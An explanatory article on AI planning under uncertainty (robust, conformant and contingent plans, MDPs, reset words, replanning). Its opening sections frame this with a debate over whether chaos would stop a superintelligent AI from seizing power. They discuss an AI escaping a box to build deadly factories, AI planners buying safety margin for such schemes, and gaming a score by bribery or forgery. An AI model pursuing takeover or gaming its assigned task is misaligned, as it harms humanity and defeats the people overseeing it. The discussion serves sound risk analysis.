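# Robust, contingent and risk-sensitive planning in artificial intelligence

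## Uncertainty, margin and the argument about friction

In artificial intelligence (AI), planning under uncertainty means choosing actions when the planner does not know exactly what state the world is in, what its actions will do, or whether its model of the world is right. Delivery robots, airline schedulers and poker programs all face this problem. Some methods look for a plan that works from every possible starting state, and others let the plan branch on what the planner sees along the way. Other methods prepare for the worst of many possible models, give extra weight to the worst outcomes, or cap the probability of failure. A plan that still works when things go badly is often slower or more expensive when things go well. Its margin is the spare time, distance, fuel, money or options that allow it to keep working.

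These methods are relevant to a dispute about the risks of very capable AI. Some writers argue that the world is too full of accidents and hidden facts for any planner, however intelligent, to carry out a long, elaborate scheme such as taking power from humanity. Their opponents answer that a capable planner would expect accidents and leave room for them.

### The friction argument

The Prussian soldier and theorist Carl von Clausewitz (1780–1831) used the term "friction" for the accidents, delays and errors that make real operations go worse than planned. Watts (1996), in *Clausewitzian Friction and Future War*, traces the earliest known use to a letter that Clausewitz sent to his future wife on 29 September 1806, less than three weeks before France defeated Prussia at Jena and Auerstedt. In it he complained about divided command rather than chance. The Prussian army had three commanders-in-chief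 and two chiefs of staff, and he feared that a gifted officer would achieve little against so many other opinions. By 1811 he was teaching students at the Berlin war college that friction had two sources: chance events, which affect everything, and the many difficulties that keep people from carrying out a precise plan precisely. American officers today speak of "fog and friction", where fog is the lack of reliable information.

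In the 1990s some of those officers expected sensors and networks to lift the fog altogether. Watts doubted it, because the winning side in the 1991 Gulf War, with far better technology, had met about as much friction as the German army did in conquering France in 1940. Hughes (2020), in *Fog, Friction, and Thinking Machines*, extended this doubt to AI, arguing that the fog might well thicken because machines would speed up decisions beyond what people can check and make deception easier. But Watts also argued that the total amount of friction matters less than the balance of it between opponents, so an army that suffers plenty can still win if its enemy suffers more.

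The best-known version of the argument about AI draws on physics. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) start from chaotic systems, in which any small uncertainty grows exponentially. In weather, the standard example, detailed simulations do worse than historical averages after about ten days. Since every measurement has some error, even a planner with unlimited computing power can predict such a system only for a limited time. Better instruments help only a little, because the length of a useful forecast grows with the logarithm of their precision. Heninger and Johnson conclude that some skills have low limits which no amount of intelligence can raise, though they accept that AI could far surpass humans in many others.

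Heninger (2023), in *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, works this out for a simplified machine with three round disks of radius $R$, a distance $L$ apart. If two paths reach a disk a tiny distance $d$ apart, they strike its curved surface at angles that differ by at least $d/R$, and the reflection doubles that difference. When the ball reaches the next disk, the two paths are at least $2Ld/R$ apart. With $R$ = 2 cm and $L$ = 5 cm, the uncertainty grows at least fivefold with every bounce. An initial error the width of an atom, $10^{-10}$ m, reaches 2.4 cm after twelve bounces. This is more than the radius of a disk, so from then on nobody can say whether the ball will hit the next disk or miss it. Measuring the starting position more precisely delays this by only a few bounces. With a camera accurate to a thousandth of a millimetre, prediction fails at the seventh bounce, and with one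 ten thousand times finer, it fails at the twelfth.

Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, apply a looser form of the idea to strategy. They expect forecasting error to rise with the time horizon until it levels off at the error of a simple rule of thumb, beyond which extra intelligence adds almost nothing. In a thought experiment, they compare a firm that has a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers with a firm run entirely by AI. They doubt that the second would have much advantage, because strategies that depend on deep trees of moves and countermoves, which they call "three-dimensional chess", break down in an unpredictable world. They cite Swedish army entrance tests, in which future doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above the average, chief executives of large firms 0.85 and mayors 0.6. They take this to mean that cognitive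 ability matters less in long-range leadership than in medicine.

That is weak evidence for a claim about machines, since all the scores lie within the ordinary human range. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), a page from the group that also published both chaos essays, offers another explanation: chief executives may also need charisma, and a firm that selects for two traits gets less of each. According to the page, the marginal benefit of intelligence falls when a system is chaotic, but humans with narrow AI tools are still unlikely to compete successfully with a superintelligence.

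### The pessimist reply

People who expect advanced AI to be dangerous (the pessimists) mostly accept the mathematics of pinball but reject Heninger's conclusion from it, arguing that predicting a ball and controlling it are different skills. Both sides accept Heninger's description of professional play, in which a good player repeatedly catches the ball on a flipper and aims it at a ramp that scores well and returns it to the flippers. Heninger thinks this confirms the ceiling, since players do well only by avoiding the chaotic part of the board. The pessimists see a refutation, because the score can keep climbing while nobody predicts anything beyond the next shot. AI Impacts also grants that an AI could beat humans at pinball, either with faster reactions or by keeping the ball out of the most chaotic regions.

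The more general reply is that faster control, better prediction and more powerful intervention can substitute for one another. A rod balanced upright on a pivot falls over, but it stays up without any measurement or forecast if the pivot vibrates up and down fast enough. Magnets in fusion reactors hold a highly unstable plasma in place by correcting disturbances before they have time to grow. In Heninger's formula, the error grows by a factor of 5 with each bounce. A player who could nudge the ball after every bounce would have to cope with only that much growth, while a player who can only launch it faces growth by a factor of $5^{12}$, or about 240 million, over 12 bounces.

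Economists have studied the same trade-off for slower decisions. Millner and Heyen (2021), in *Prediction*, model a decision-maker adapting to a changing environment, and note that short-run forecasts can partly replace long-run ones if the decision-maker can keep adjusting. A summary from the American Economic Association gives the contrasting example of a farmer, who must choose a crop at the start of the season and cannot change it if the weather is bad.

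The farmer's case shows a limit to the reply. A controller can control an unstable system only while it keeps observing and correcting it. AI Impacts makes this point about weather, which people can influence by seeding clouds, but only if they revise what they do every day. A planner that gets a single move, or that has to stay hidden between moves, is in much the same position as the farmer. Where other people are part of the system, they make corrections too, possibly in the opposite direction.

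The pessimists also expect a good planner to avoid plans that rest on predicting the unpredictable. For example, forecasting individual hurricanes months ahead is hopeless and steering them may also be impossible, but changing insurance rules so that people gradually move away from the coast could limit the damage without a forecast of any particular storm. AI Impacts describes the opposite sort of plan, which appears in a story that circulates about superintelligence. An AI shut in a box makes a remark that slightly alters the listener's tone of voice in the next conversation, starting a chain of consequences that ends in factories that can kill everyone. Both sides can agree that chaos rules this plan out, because a competent planner would have no reason to choose it.

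A planner also doesn't have to accept the task as its designers defined it. *Hacking Pinball High Scores*, a page on the website of the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen, lists dozens of ways to get credit for a high score without playing well, including hiring a professional, bribing the machine's owner and forging a photograph. Theorems about bouncing balls don't apply to these methods, but the methods have friction of their own. For example, the owner may refuse the bribe or talk about it afterwards.

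### What the reply takes for granted

Put in planning terms, the pessimists' reply is that a stronger planner need not predict everything, because it can choose plans with enough margin to survive surprises. This goes somewhat further than their own wording, which is about control and avoidance more than spare time or fuel. The reply rests on three assumptions.

1. **Margin can be bought.** Among the plans open to the planner, at least one survives the likely mishaps and still reaches the goal. The pessimists state this for particular cases such as pinball, and they say that most systems offer many places to intervene. That it holds for most goals worth worrying about is an inference. Millner and Heyen's result comes with a condition attached, namely that the decision-maker can adjust.
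2. **The price is bearable.** The pessimists do not argue for this one, so it is wholly inferred. Pinball hides the question, because there the safe style of play is also the one that scores. The only cost Heninger mentions is that the game becomes boring.
3. **Capable planners do buy it.** The pessimists state this as an expectation: only a fool gets into situations that call for genius when it was possible to stay out of them. They do not offer it as a finding about existing systems.

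One of their illustrations shows how easy it is to overlook the reward an agent may have to give up for safety. The agent chooses between an action that leads to total chaos and one that yields the largest possible reward. An agent that learns from rewards will settle on the second and never needs to understand the chaos. That is correct, but the safe action in this example also yields the most reward. The difficult cases are those where safety yields less, because a planner that considers only its average result may then have good reason to reject the safety margin.

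### Two roads and some vocabulary

A small example makes these terms exact. A driver must choose between two roads. The short one takes 10 minutes, or 60 if it is blocked, which happens with probability 0.1. The long one always takes 20 minutes.

| | Short road open (0.9) | Short road blocked (0.1) | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the short road | 10 min | 60 min | 15 min | 60 min |
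| Take the long road | 20 min | 20 min | 20 min | 20 min |

The standard model for choices of this kind is the Markov decision process (MDP). Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, defines it by a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each step, the probabilities of moving from one state to the next under each action, and a distribution over starting states. "Markov" means that the probabilities of what comes next depend only on the current state and action. The driver at the junction is in one state and has two actions. Choosing the short road leads to a clear run with probability 0.9 and to a jam with probability 0.1, and the reward is minus the number of minutes spent.

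A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state or, in the most general case, after each history of states and actions. It may pick at random. In a problem with many steps, a common way to score a policy is by its expected discounted return, the average of

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and less than 1, makes later rewards count for less. Foresight enters because an action with a good immediate reward can lead to a state from which nothing good follows. It is also expensive. Grand-Clément notes that the effort of most algorithms grows in proportion to $1/(1-\gamma)$, so that moving $\gamma$ from 0.9 to 0.99 makes the problem roughly ten times harder.

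An MDP assumes that the planner can see the current state. In a partially observable MDP, or POMDP, the planner gets only clues to it. The driver faces a POMDP if the blockage is already there, out of sight around the bend, when the driver reaches the junction. The driver then has to rely on a belief state, which is the set of states that fit what the driver knows or, when odds are available, a probability for each of them. At first the belief is 0.1 for "blocked". Suppose the traffic news reports a jam on 80% of the days when there is one and, mistakenly, on 10% of the days when there is none. After hearing a report of a jam, the driver should raise the probability of "blocked" to 0.08/(0.08 + 0.09), or about 0.47, which raises the short route's average time to more than 33 minutes.

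All of these calculations use a nominal model, the planner's single best estimate of how the world behaves. One of Grand-Clément's examples shows how an error in this model can lead to the wrong choice. From the starting state, one action leads to a good state with probability $p$ and to a bad state otherwise, while the other action has these odds reversed. A planner that believes $p$ is 0.6 will always choose the first action. If $p is actually 0.4$, the first action is the worse one, and the planner cannot detect the mistake from its calculations.

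### Three kinds of uncertainty

Being unsure whether the road is blocked, being unsure how often it gets blocked, and having overlooked something are three different problems.

With **known odds**, the planner has a list of what can happen and a reliable probability for each item. The driver who knows that the road is blocked one day in ten has known odds, and so does someone who faces a simple chaotic system. Heninger and Johnson point out that the statistics of such a system often remain predictable when its path does not, just as climate records still give some information about the weather a month from now. A planner with good statistics can weigh its options without forecasting any single event.

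With **unknown odds over known possibilities**, the list of possibilities is complete but their probabilities are uncertain. Suppose the driver knows only that the chance of a blockage is between 0.05 and 0.3. The short road then takes between 12.5 and 25 minutes on average, so the driver cannot tell whether it beats the long road. Heninger and Johnson describe some chaotic systems that also belong here, because their statistics drift unpredictably.

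The planner's model leaves out **possibilities nobody listed**. Suppose a bridge on the long road collapses overnight. In the model, the long road always takes 20 minutes, but that is no longer true. Such a change is called a novelty, and the planner's probabilities and worst cases don't cover it. Choosing the long road gives no protection against the collapse, but an hour of spare time gives some protection against both the collapse and the jam. A planner can therefore hold margin against a surprise without having named it, provided the margin is large enough to absorb it.

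Clausewitz's friction covers all three, and the two sides of the AI debate do not always mean the same one. The pinball essay is about unpredictability within a system whose rules are simple and fully known, which is where planning methods are strongest. A general whose orders go astray because of a rivalry at headquarters may be facing something the plan never included. Evidence that planners cope well with the first kind of trouble is little guide to how they cope with the second.

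### The price of robustness

Under the nominal model, the short road takes 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 60 = 15 minutes on average, and the long road takes 20. Choosing the long road adds 5 minutes, or a third, to the average travel time but reduces the worst case from 60 minutes to 20. Those 5 minutes are the price of robustness, which is the performance lost under the nominal model by choosing a plan that does better in bad cases.

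The extra time the long road takes depends on how likely the short road is to be blocked. If that probability is $p$, the short road averages $10 + 50p$ minutes, so the long road takes $10 - 50p$ minutes more on average. The difference is 9 minutes at $p = 0.02$ and zero at $p = 0.2$. Above that, the long road is faster on average, so there is no trade-off. In this example, margin adds the most time when the mishap is rare, which is also when the planner has had the fewest chances to learn how bad the mishap is.

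Whether losing 5 minutes is acceptable depends on what the driver is trying to do. If the driver has a train to catch in 30 minutes, taking the long road removes the one-in-ten chance of missing it, and the lost minutes hardly matter. If the train leaves in 15 minutes, the driver will always miss it on the long road but catch it nine times in ten on the short one, so neither road provides a safety margin. A race also involves the balance between opponents that Watts wrote about. A driver who always takes the long road loses to a rival on the short road nine days out of ten, and wins by 40 minutes on the tenth.

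## Plans that succeed without sensing

A driver with 30 minutes to catch a train is sure to catch it by taking the long road, whether or not the short road is blocked. "Take the long road" is a conformant plan, which is a fixed sequence of actions that reaches the goal from every possible starting state without sensing. The definition doesn't depend on probabilities, so taking the short road, which is blocked one day in ten, would not be a conformant plan even if the road were blocked only one day in a million.

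Planning without sensing is useful when information is hard to get but acting is easy. *Conformant Graphplan* (Smith and Weld, 1998) gives the example of a surgical instrument, which may be hard to test for sterility but is easy to sterilize. *Conformant Planning via Symbolic Model Checking* (Cimatti and Roveri, 2000) mentions a microprocessor that has just been switched on, whose internal state is unknown and unobservable.

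### The bomb in the toilet

In the field's standard example, one of two packages contains an armed bomb, and the planner cannot look inside them. Dunking a package in a toilet disarms any bomb inside. The only safe plan is to dunk every package, whether there are two or a hundred, because the bomb could be in any package the plan skips.

Cimatti and Roveri use a harder version. The toilet may be clogged at the start, and each dunk may clog it. Nothing can be dunked in a clogged toilet, but flushing always clears it. The goal is a disarmed bomb and a clear toilet. Cimatti and Roveri allow an action only if it can be carried out in every state the planner considers possible. They reject plans that risk attempting an impossible action as "reckless", like starting to repair an electrical device that may still be live. The shortest plan has five steps.

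| Action | What the planner knows afterwards | States still possible |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | Bomb armed, in package 1 or 2; toilet clear or clogged | 4 |
| Flush | Bomb armed, in package 1 or 2; toilet clear | 2 |
| Dunk package 1 | Bomb disarmed if in package 1, armed if in package 2; toilet clear or clogged | 4 |
| Flush | Bomb disarmed if in package 1, armed if in package 2; toilet clear | 2 |
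| Dunk package 2 | Bomb disarmed, in package 1 or 2; toilet clear or clogged | 4 |
| Flush | Bomb disarmed, in package 1 or 2; toilet clear | 2 |

Each flush halves the belief state, and each dunk doubles it again by making the condition of the toilet uncertain. Two states remain at the end, so the planner never determines where the bomb was, but the plan still succeeds because both states satisfy the goal.

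### Finding such plans

A person can solve this puzzle quickly, but the general problem is harder than ordinary planning because a single plan has to work from every possible starting state. In the worst case, deciding whether a conformant plan even exists takes memory that grows exponentially with the size of the problem's description. Much of the research has therefore looked for ways to avoid checking the possibilities one by one.

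Smith and Weld's Conformant Graphplan extends Graphplan, a planner for problems without uncertainty. Graphplan builds alternating layers of facts that could be true and actions that could be taken, and marks pairs that exclude each other. Once all the goals appear in one layer without a conflict, it searches backwards for a plan. Conformant Graphplan builds one such graph for each possible world. But the same plan has to work in every world, so an action chosen for one world can have unwanted effects in another. If every dunk clogs the toilet, for example, dunking package 1 may work in one world's graph and dunking package 2 in the other's. A plan that contains both fails, because the first dunk clogs the toilet in both worlds and prevents the second. Conformant Graphplan therefore checks what each action would do in all the other worlds, and marks some pairs of actions as incompatible across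 worlds before the search begins.

This marking made planning much faster. With one toilet and five packages, Conformant Graphplan needed 0.21 seconds on a 1990s Macintosh, against 119 seconds without the cross-world marks. UDTPOP, the faster of two older planners in the comparison, took 149 seconds. With six packages, only the full version found a plan within five minutes, taking 0.94 seconds. However, the number of worlds doubles with every independent yes-or-no unknown, even one irrelevant to the bomb. Adding one such irrelevant unknown to the six-package problem raised the time to 38 seconds, and with two the planner found no plan.

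Cimatti and Roveri describe sets of states with logical formulas instead of listing the worlds individually. The formula "the bomb is armed" covers all four starting states in the table. Their program stores these formulas as binary decision diagrams, which are networks of yes-or-no tests whose size need not grow with the number of states. The diagrams omit facts that don't affect whether a formula is true.

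The search runs backwards from the goal. For each action, the program computes the largest set of states in which the action is possible and certain to lead to the goal. Flushing works from any state in which the bomb is disarmed. Neither dunk works as a last step, because it might leave the toilet clogged. One step further back, dunking package 1 and then flushing works whenever the toilet is clear, except when an armed bomb is in package 2. After five rounds, the program finds a set that contains every possible starting state, and it stops. Because it tries shorter plans first, no plan is shorter than the one it returns. If it runs out of new sets before then, there is no conformant plan.

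The weakness of this method is that the number of sets of states can be huge. The bomb problem has 8 states and only 255 non-empty sets, but a problem with 20 yes-or-no facts has about a million states, and the number of sets is 2 to the power of that number. In practice the search visits only a small fraction of them. Cimatti and Roveri report that their planner beat Conformant Graphplan and two other planners on every problem where they could compare them, sometimes by orders of magnitude.

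Palacios and Geffner (2009), in *Compiling Uncertainty Away in Conformant Planning Problems with Bounded Width*, translate a conformant planning problem into one that an ordinary planner can solve. They replace plain facts with conditional ones, such as "if the bomb was in package 1 at the start, it is disarmed now". Dunking package 1 makes this statement true wherever the bomb is, and dunking package 2 does the same for the matching statement about package 2. The translation also adds artificial "merge" actions, which change nothing in the world but let the planner reason by cases. Since the bomb was in one package or the other and is now disarmed in either case, the planner can conclude that it is disarmed. Deleting the merges from the finished plan leaves a conformant plan.

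If the translation used a separate condition for every possible starting state, it would grow as fast as the number of those states. How much of this growth is unavoidable depends on the problem's **conformant width**, which is roughly the number of unknowns the planner has to consider together to settle any one goal or precondition. Suppose there are ten bombs, each hidden in one of its own two packages. There are $2^{10}$ = 1,024 possible starting states, but the width is only 1, because whether a bomb is disarmed depends only on where that bomb was. Twenty conditions are enough, one for each package. If a single goal depended on all ten locations jointly, the width would be 10.

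Palacios and Geffner prove that a complete translation grows exponentially with the width, but only polynomially with the size of the problem when the width is fixed. They also prove that every problem of bounded width has a fairly small set of critical starting states, and that any plan that works from all of these works from every other starting state. For the ten bombs, two starting states are enough, one with every bomb in its first package and one with every bomb in its second. A plan that succeeds from both must dunk all twenty packages, so it also succeeds from the other 1,022.

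T0, a planner built on this translation, performed best in the conformant track of the 2006 International Planning Competition. Most of the benchmark problems have bounded width, which is encouraging, but researchers wrote those problems, and a plan in a less tidy setting may depend on many unknowns at once. In its basic form, the translation also assumes that only the starting state is uncertain and that every action has a predictable effect.

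### Removing uncertainty by acting

After a flush, the toilet is certain to be clear, so the plan needs no step to check it. Engineers use the same principle to line up parts in factories. In the 1980s the roboticists Michael Erdmann and Matthew Mason showed how a robot could orient a part without sensors by tilting a tray, so that the part slid against the walls and came to rest in a predictable position. Ken Goldberg proved in 1993 that a gripper with two parallel jaws and no sensors can orient any part with a polygonal outline, up to the part's symmetry, through a fixed series of squeezes.

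A gripper can orient a rectangular block on a table without sensing its angle. If the block slides along the jaws without friction, it turns as they close until two opposite sides lie flat against them. For a block twice as long as it is wide, these are the long sides if they start within about 63 degrees of the jaws, and the short sides otherwise. One squeeze therefore reduces an infinite number of possible angles to two. The gripper then opens, turns by 45 degrees and squeezes again. In both cases the long sides are now 45 degrees from the jaws, so they end up flat against them. The block's orientation is then known, except for which end is which.

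Automata theory studies the same idea in its simplest form. An automaton here is a set of states and a set of letters, where each letter moves every state to a definite next state. A reset word is a string of letters that brings the automaton to the same final state from any starting state. In one example from *Shortest Synchronizing Words on Product Automata* (Fernau and Rystsov, 2026), the states form a row, and the only letter moves the automaton one place to the right unless it is already at the end. With $k$ states, repeating the letter $k-1$ times always resets the automaton, much as pushing a box along a shelf eventually brings it to the wall.

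A less obvious example has three states. The letter $b$ moves 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1. The letter $a$ moves 3 to 1 and leaves 1 and 2 where they are. The word $abba$ then has this effect on the set of possible states:

$$\{1,2,3\} \xrightarrow{a} \{1,2\} \xrightarrow{b} \{2,3\} \xrightarrow{b} \{1,3\} \xrightarrow{a} \{1\}$$

Only $a$ reduces the number of possible states, because it sends two different states to the same state. The letter $b$ moves the possibilities around until $a$ can merge another pair. An automaton whose letters all worked like $b$ could never be reset, and likewise a planner whose actions are all reversible cannot remove any uncertainty without sensing.

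*Quadratic reset bounds for finite maximal prefix codes* (Chadha, 2026) gives a practical case in which a receiver starts decoding partway through a message. If the codewords are $a$, $ba$ and $bb$, the letter $a$ always completes a codeword, so the receiver can locate the start of the next one. If the codewords are $aa$, $ab$, $ba$ and $bb$, the receiver cannot determine from any message whether it is one letter out of step.

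Testing whether an automaton has a reset word is easy. *Synchronizing Automata* (Szykuła, 2026) describes an algorithm whose running time grows with the square of the number of states. It checks whether every pair of states can be merged, and if so, merging one pair after another will reset the whole automaton. Finding the length of the shortest reset word is much harder. The three-state automaton belongs to a family that Jan Černý introduced. According to the *List of Results on the Černý Conjecture and Reset Thresholds* (2025), the shortest reset word for the family's $n$-state member has length $(n-1)^2$. The Černý conjecture is that no $n$-state automaton with a reset word needs a longer one.

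The conjecture was still open in November 2026, when Fernau and Rystsov published their paper. The best upper bound that Szykuła lists for all automata is about $0.1654n^3$, slightly better than the bound of roughly $n^3/6$ that had stood for 33 years. Progress has been faster on special classes. In July 2026, *The Černý Conjecture for One-Cluster Automata via Annular Spectral Descent* (Zhu, 2026) gave a proof, obtained through OpenAI's Codex, for automata in which repeating one letter always leads into the same cycle. For the decoders in Chadha's paper, if the longest codeword has $k$ letters and the decoder can be reset, $(k-1)(4k-5)$ letters are enough to reset it, however many states it has.

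These are all worst cases. Szykuła cites a proof by Chapuy and Perarnau that a random two-letter automaton very probably has a reset word of length at most on the order of $\sqrt{n}\log n$. Experiments suggest that the typical length grows like $\sqrt{n}$. With 10,000 states, $\sqrt{n}$ is 100, while $(n-1)^2$ is almost 100 million.

### The cost of not looking

A plan made without sensing usually needs extra actions. In Smith and Weld's tests with one toilet, where every dunk clogs it, the plan for two packages has three steps: dunk, flush, dunk. Each further package adds a flush and a dunk, so $n$ packages take $2n-1$ steps and seven packages take 13.

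Now suppose the planner can open a package and look inside, which counts as one step. With seven packages it has to open at most six, because if those are harmless the bomb must be in the seventh. It then dunks only the package with the bomb, so it never needs to flush. This takes 7 steps at worst and just under 5 on average if the bomb is equally likely to be in any package. The plan that doesn't look is roughly twice as long as this worst case and nearly three times as long as the average. If a single scan could show where the bomb was, two steps would be enough for any number of packages, while the plan that doesn't look would still get longer with each one.

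In Černý's automata the difference is larger still. A controller that sees the current state can bring the automaton to state 1 in at most $n-1$ letters, by applying $b$ until the automaton reaches state $n$ and then applying $a$. Without seeing the state, the controller needs $(n-1)^2$ letters. For ten states, that is 81 letters instead of 9.

The extra actions can also do damage. The harmless packages all end up soaked, and a doctor who treats a patient for every disease that fits the symptoms has to find drugs that don't interact badly. Smith and Weld note that branching plans make more sense when sensing takes few resources and acting takes many or is dangerous.

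Sometimes no conformant plan exists. If every dunk clogs the toilet and it cannot be flushed, the planner can dunk only one of the two packages, so no fixed sequence of actions is certain to disarm the bomb. Opening one package first would show which one holds the bomb, and the planner could then disarm it in two steps. The pessimists' assumption that a planner can gain a safety margin by accepting a less efficient plan therefore holds here only if the planner can sense.

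## Plans that branch on what is observed

A contingent plan has branches, and the planner follows one or another depending on what it observes along the way. An example is a plan to open a package first and then dunk whichever one holds the bomb.

*Bounded Branching and Modalities in Non-Deterministic Planning* (Bonet, 2006) compares such plans with fixed sequences of actions using the game of Mastermind, in which a codebreaker works out a hidden row of colours. After each guess, the codemaker reveals how many colours are in the right place and how many are right but misplaced. The codebreaker's strategy is a tree, because each guess depends on the answers so far. In static Mastermind, a variant of the game, the codebreaker has to submit every guess before hearing any answer. With three positions and three colours, three fixed guesses are enough to identify any code. A fixed list is also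 easier to store and carry out than a tree, so branching is worthwhile only if it makes a plan shorter, reduces the resources it uses, or makes a plan possible at all.

### Searching against every outcome

AND-OR search is named for its two kinds of node. At an OR node, the planner chooses among actions and needs only one that works. At an AND node, the branches are the possible outcomes of an action. The planner can't control which outcome occurs, so it has to solve them all.

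In the version of the bomb problem with two packages and a toilet that can take only one dunk, the search goes as follows:

1. The start is an OR node. The planner can dunk package 1, dunk package 2, or open package 1. (Opening package 2 works the same way.)
2. Dunking package 1 clogs the toilet while the bomb may still be armed in package 2. Nothing can disarm it from there, so the search rejects this action, and it rejects dunking package 2 for the same reason.
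3. Opening package 1 leads to an AND node with two outcomes. If the bomb is there, dunking package 1 reaches the goal. If it is not, the bomb must be in package 2, and dunking that reaches the goal.
4. Both outcomes now have a solution, so opening package 1 is a solution to the whole problem.

When the planner can always see the current state, it can also work backwards from the goal. *FONDANT* (Aminof, Nguyen and Rubin, 2026) describes the standard construction. It starts with the set of goal states and adds every state in which some action leads into the set whatever its outcome. Repeating this until no new state qualifies gives all the states from which the planner can guarantee success. A plan with this guarantee is a **strong plan**, while a **weak plan** reaches the goal under at least one possible sequence of outcomes.

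Many ordinary tasks have no strong plan, because an action might fail any number of times in a row. A **strong cyclic plan** retries the action until it succeeds and never enters a state from which the goal is unreachable. It is guaranteed to reach the goal only if we assume fairness, meaning that an action repeated forever keeps producing each of its possible outcomes. Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026) point out in *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* that fairness does not limit the number of attempts, so the cost of a plan with such a loop has no upper limit.

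In an air-travel problem described by Younes, Littman and colleagues (2005) in *The First Probabilistic Track of the International Planning Competition*, each attempt to finish boarding a plane succeeds with probability 1/20, so boarding takes 20 attempts on average. But the probability that 60 attempts all fail is $0.95^{60}$, or about 4.6%, so a plan that retries until it succeeds needs a lot of spare time if there is a deadline. The fairness assumption can also be false, since pushing again may open a door that sticks but not one that is locked.

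### The value of looking

Suppose the driver from the two-road example can take 2 minutes to walk to the bend and see whether the short road is blocked. The driver then takes the short road if it is open and the long road otherwise.

| | Short road open (0.9) | Short road blocked (0.1) | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the short road | 10 min | 60 min | 15 min | 60 min |
| Take the long road | 20 min | 20 min | 20 min | 20 min |
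| Check, then choose | 12 min | 22 min | 13 min | 22 min |

Checking is faster on average than either road, beating the short road by 2 minutes, and its worst case is only 2 minutes longer than the long road's. The long road had a price of robustness of 5 minutes. In this example, the information gained by checking improves both efficiency and safety.

The value of information is how much knowing something before choosing improves the average result. If the driver could learn the state of the road instantly, the average trip would take 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 20 = 11 minutes, 4 minutes less than the average for the short road. A check that takes less than 4 minutes therefore shortens the average trip.

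Whether checking shortens the average journey depends on how often the road is blocked. If the probability is $p$, checking takes $12 + 10p$ minutes on average and taking the short road without checking takes $10 + 50p$, so the 2-minute check is faster on average only when $p$ is above 0.05. On a road that is blocked one day in fifty, the check is a safety margin that adds 1.2 minutes to the average journey, while always taking the long road would add 9 minutes.

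Unreliable information can improve the average outcome without removing the worst case. The traffic news described earlier reports 80% of jams and wrongly reports one on 10% of clear days. A driver who takes the long road whenever the news reports a jam needs 12.7 minutes on average, slightly less than with the check, because listening takes no extra time. But on 2% of days the news fails to report a jam, and the driver spends 60 minutes on the short road.

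Observing before acting can also let the planner put its actions in a better order. In Fileworld, a problem that Younes and colleagues designed, a clerk has to sort 30 documents into 5 folders. Fetching a folder costs 100, filing a document costs 1, and finding out where a document belongs is free. Fetching a folder for each document in turn costs 3,030, while checking all the documents first and fetching each folder once costs at most 530.

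In all these cases, the planner gets the information in time to use it. By contrast, a driver who discovers the jam by joining it can no longer avoid it, and a farmer learns the season's weather only after choosing the crop.

### Plans with few branches

A plan with a branch for every outcome quickly becomes very large. If each action has two possible outcomes, a tree 20 steps deep has $2^{20}$ endings, about a million. Storing one action for each state avoids repeating parts of the tree, but the number of states can grow exponentially with the number of facts that describe them.

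Meuleau and Smith (2003), in *Optimal Limited Contingency Planning*, give practical reasons to limit the number of branches in a Mars rover's daily plans. Scientists and operators must be able to understand and change the plan. Engineers have limited time to simulate its effects on power, temperature and movement, and the rover has limited storage and a slow link to Earth. Meuleau and Smith therefore look for the best plan with at most $k$ branch points.

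Their method lets the planner branch at most $k$ times. It makes $k + 1$ copies of the planning problem, one for each number of branch points remaining, from 0 to $k$. Within a copy, the planner acts without observations and tracks only a probability for each state. A special "observe-and-branch" action reveals an observation and moves the planner to the copy with one fewer branch point. The algorithm first solves the copy with no branch points, which amounts to finding the best fixed sequence of actions. It then uses those results to solve the copy with one branch point, and so on.

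In the two-road example, the best plan with no branch points is to take the short road, which averages 15 minutes. Adding one branch point after the 2-minute check lowers the average to 13 minutes. A second branch point would not help, because the check leaves nothing more to find out. A rover team could use the same comparison on a larger problem to measure how much performance they give up by keeping the plan simple.

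A small plan can still be hard to find. Bonet proves that, in the worst case, deciding whether a plan with at most $k$ branch points exists is as hard as deciding whether a plan with none exists. Limiting the number of branches helps the people and machines that use the plan, but if the planner can observe the state, the limit makes the problem no easier and probably harder.

### Replanning when something goes wrong

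A planner can avoid preparing branches by assuming that everything will go well and making a new plan when it does not. In *Probabilistic Temporal Planning*, a tutorial that uses a rover as its example, Mausam, Smith and Thiébaux list processing power, safety, lost opportunities and dead ends as problems with this approach. They also see problems with the alternatives, calling conservative plans "wasteful" and conditional plans "very difficult".

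Replanning did surprisingly well in 2004, when the International Planning Competition first included probabilistic problems. Younes and colleagues, who ran that part of the competition, gave ten planners 20 problems. Each planner had 15 minutes to make up to 30 attempts at each problem. The overall winner was FF-Replan, which Yoon, Fern and Givan (2007) later described in *FF-Replan*. The program kept only the most likely outcome of each action and dropped the probabilities. It then gave the resulting problem to FF, a fast planner for problems without uncertainty, and followed FF's plan. When something unexpected happened, it called FF again from the new state.

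Yoon and colleagues also tested a later version that turns every possible outcome into a separate action, so the planner plans as if it could choose the outcome. The table gives the total number of attempts that reached the goal, calculated from their results. The runner-up, mGPT, took the probabilities into account.

| | FF-Replan, 2004 entry | mGPT, runner-up | FF-Replan, later version |
|---|---|---|---|
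| Blocksworld and Boxworld (420 attempts) | 360 | 150 | 420 |
| The other six problems (180 attempts) | 54 | 106 | 112 |
| All problems (600 attempts) | 414 | 256 | 532 |

The 2004 entry won largely because of the choice of problems. Fourteen of the 20 came from Blocksworld, where a planner stacks blocks that slip onto the table a quarter of the time, or Boxworld, where trucks end up in the wrong city a fifth of the time. These mishaps cause delays but can always be corrected. On the remaining problems, the 2004 entry succeeded about half as often as mGPT.

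The later version also did well on the 2006 competition problems, though Yoon and colleagues ran it outside the contest. It reached the goal in 77% of attempts, against 54% for the official winner, and had the highest success rate in five of the nine domains. But it could use many more actions than necessary. In Blocksworld, its successful attempts took 73 actions on average, compared with 37 for another planner that solved every problem. Yoon and colleagues say the success rates were high partly because most competition problems did not test the full difficulty of planning with probabilities.

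Replanning resembles playing pinball by correcting each shot instead of predicting the whole game. FF-Replan's record supports this approach when the planner can repair its mistakes.

### Mistakes that replanning cannot repair

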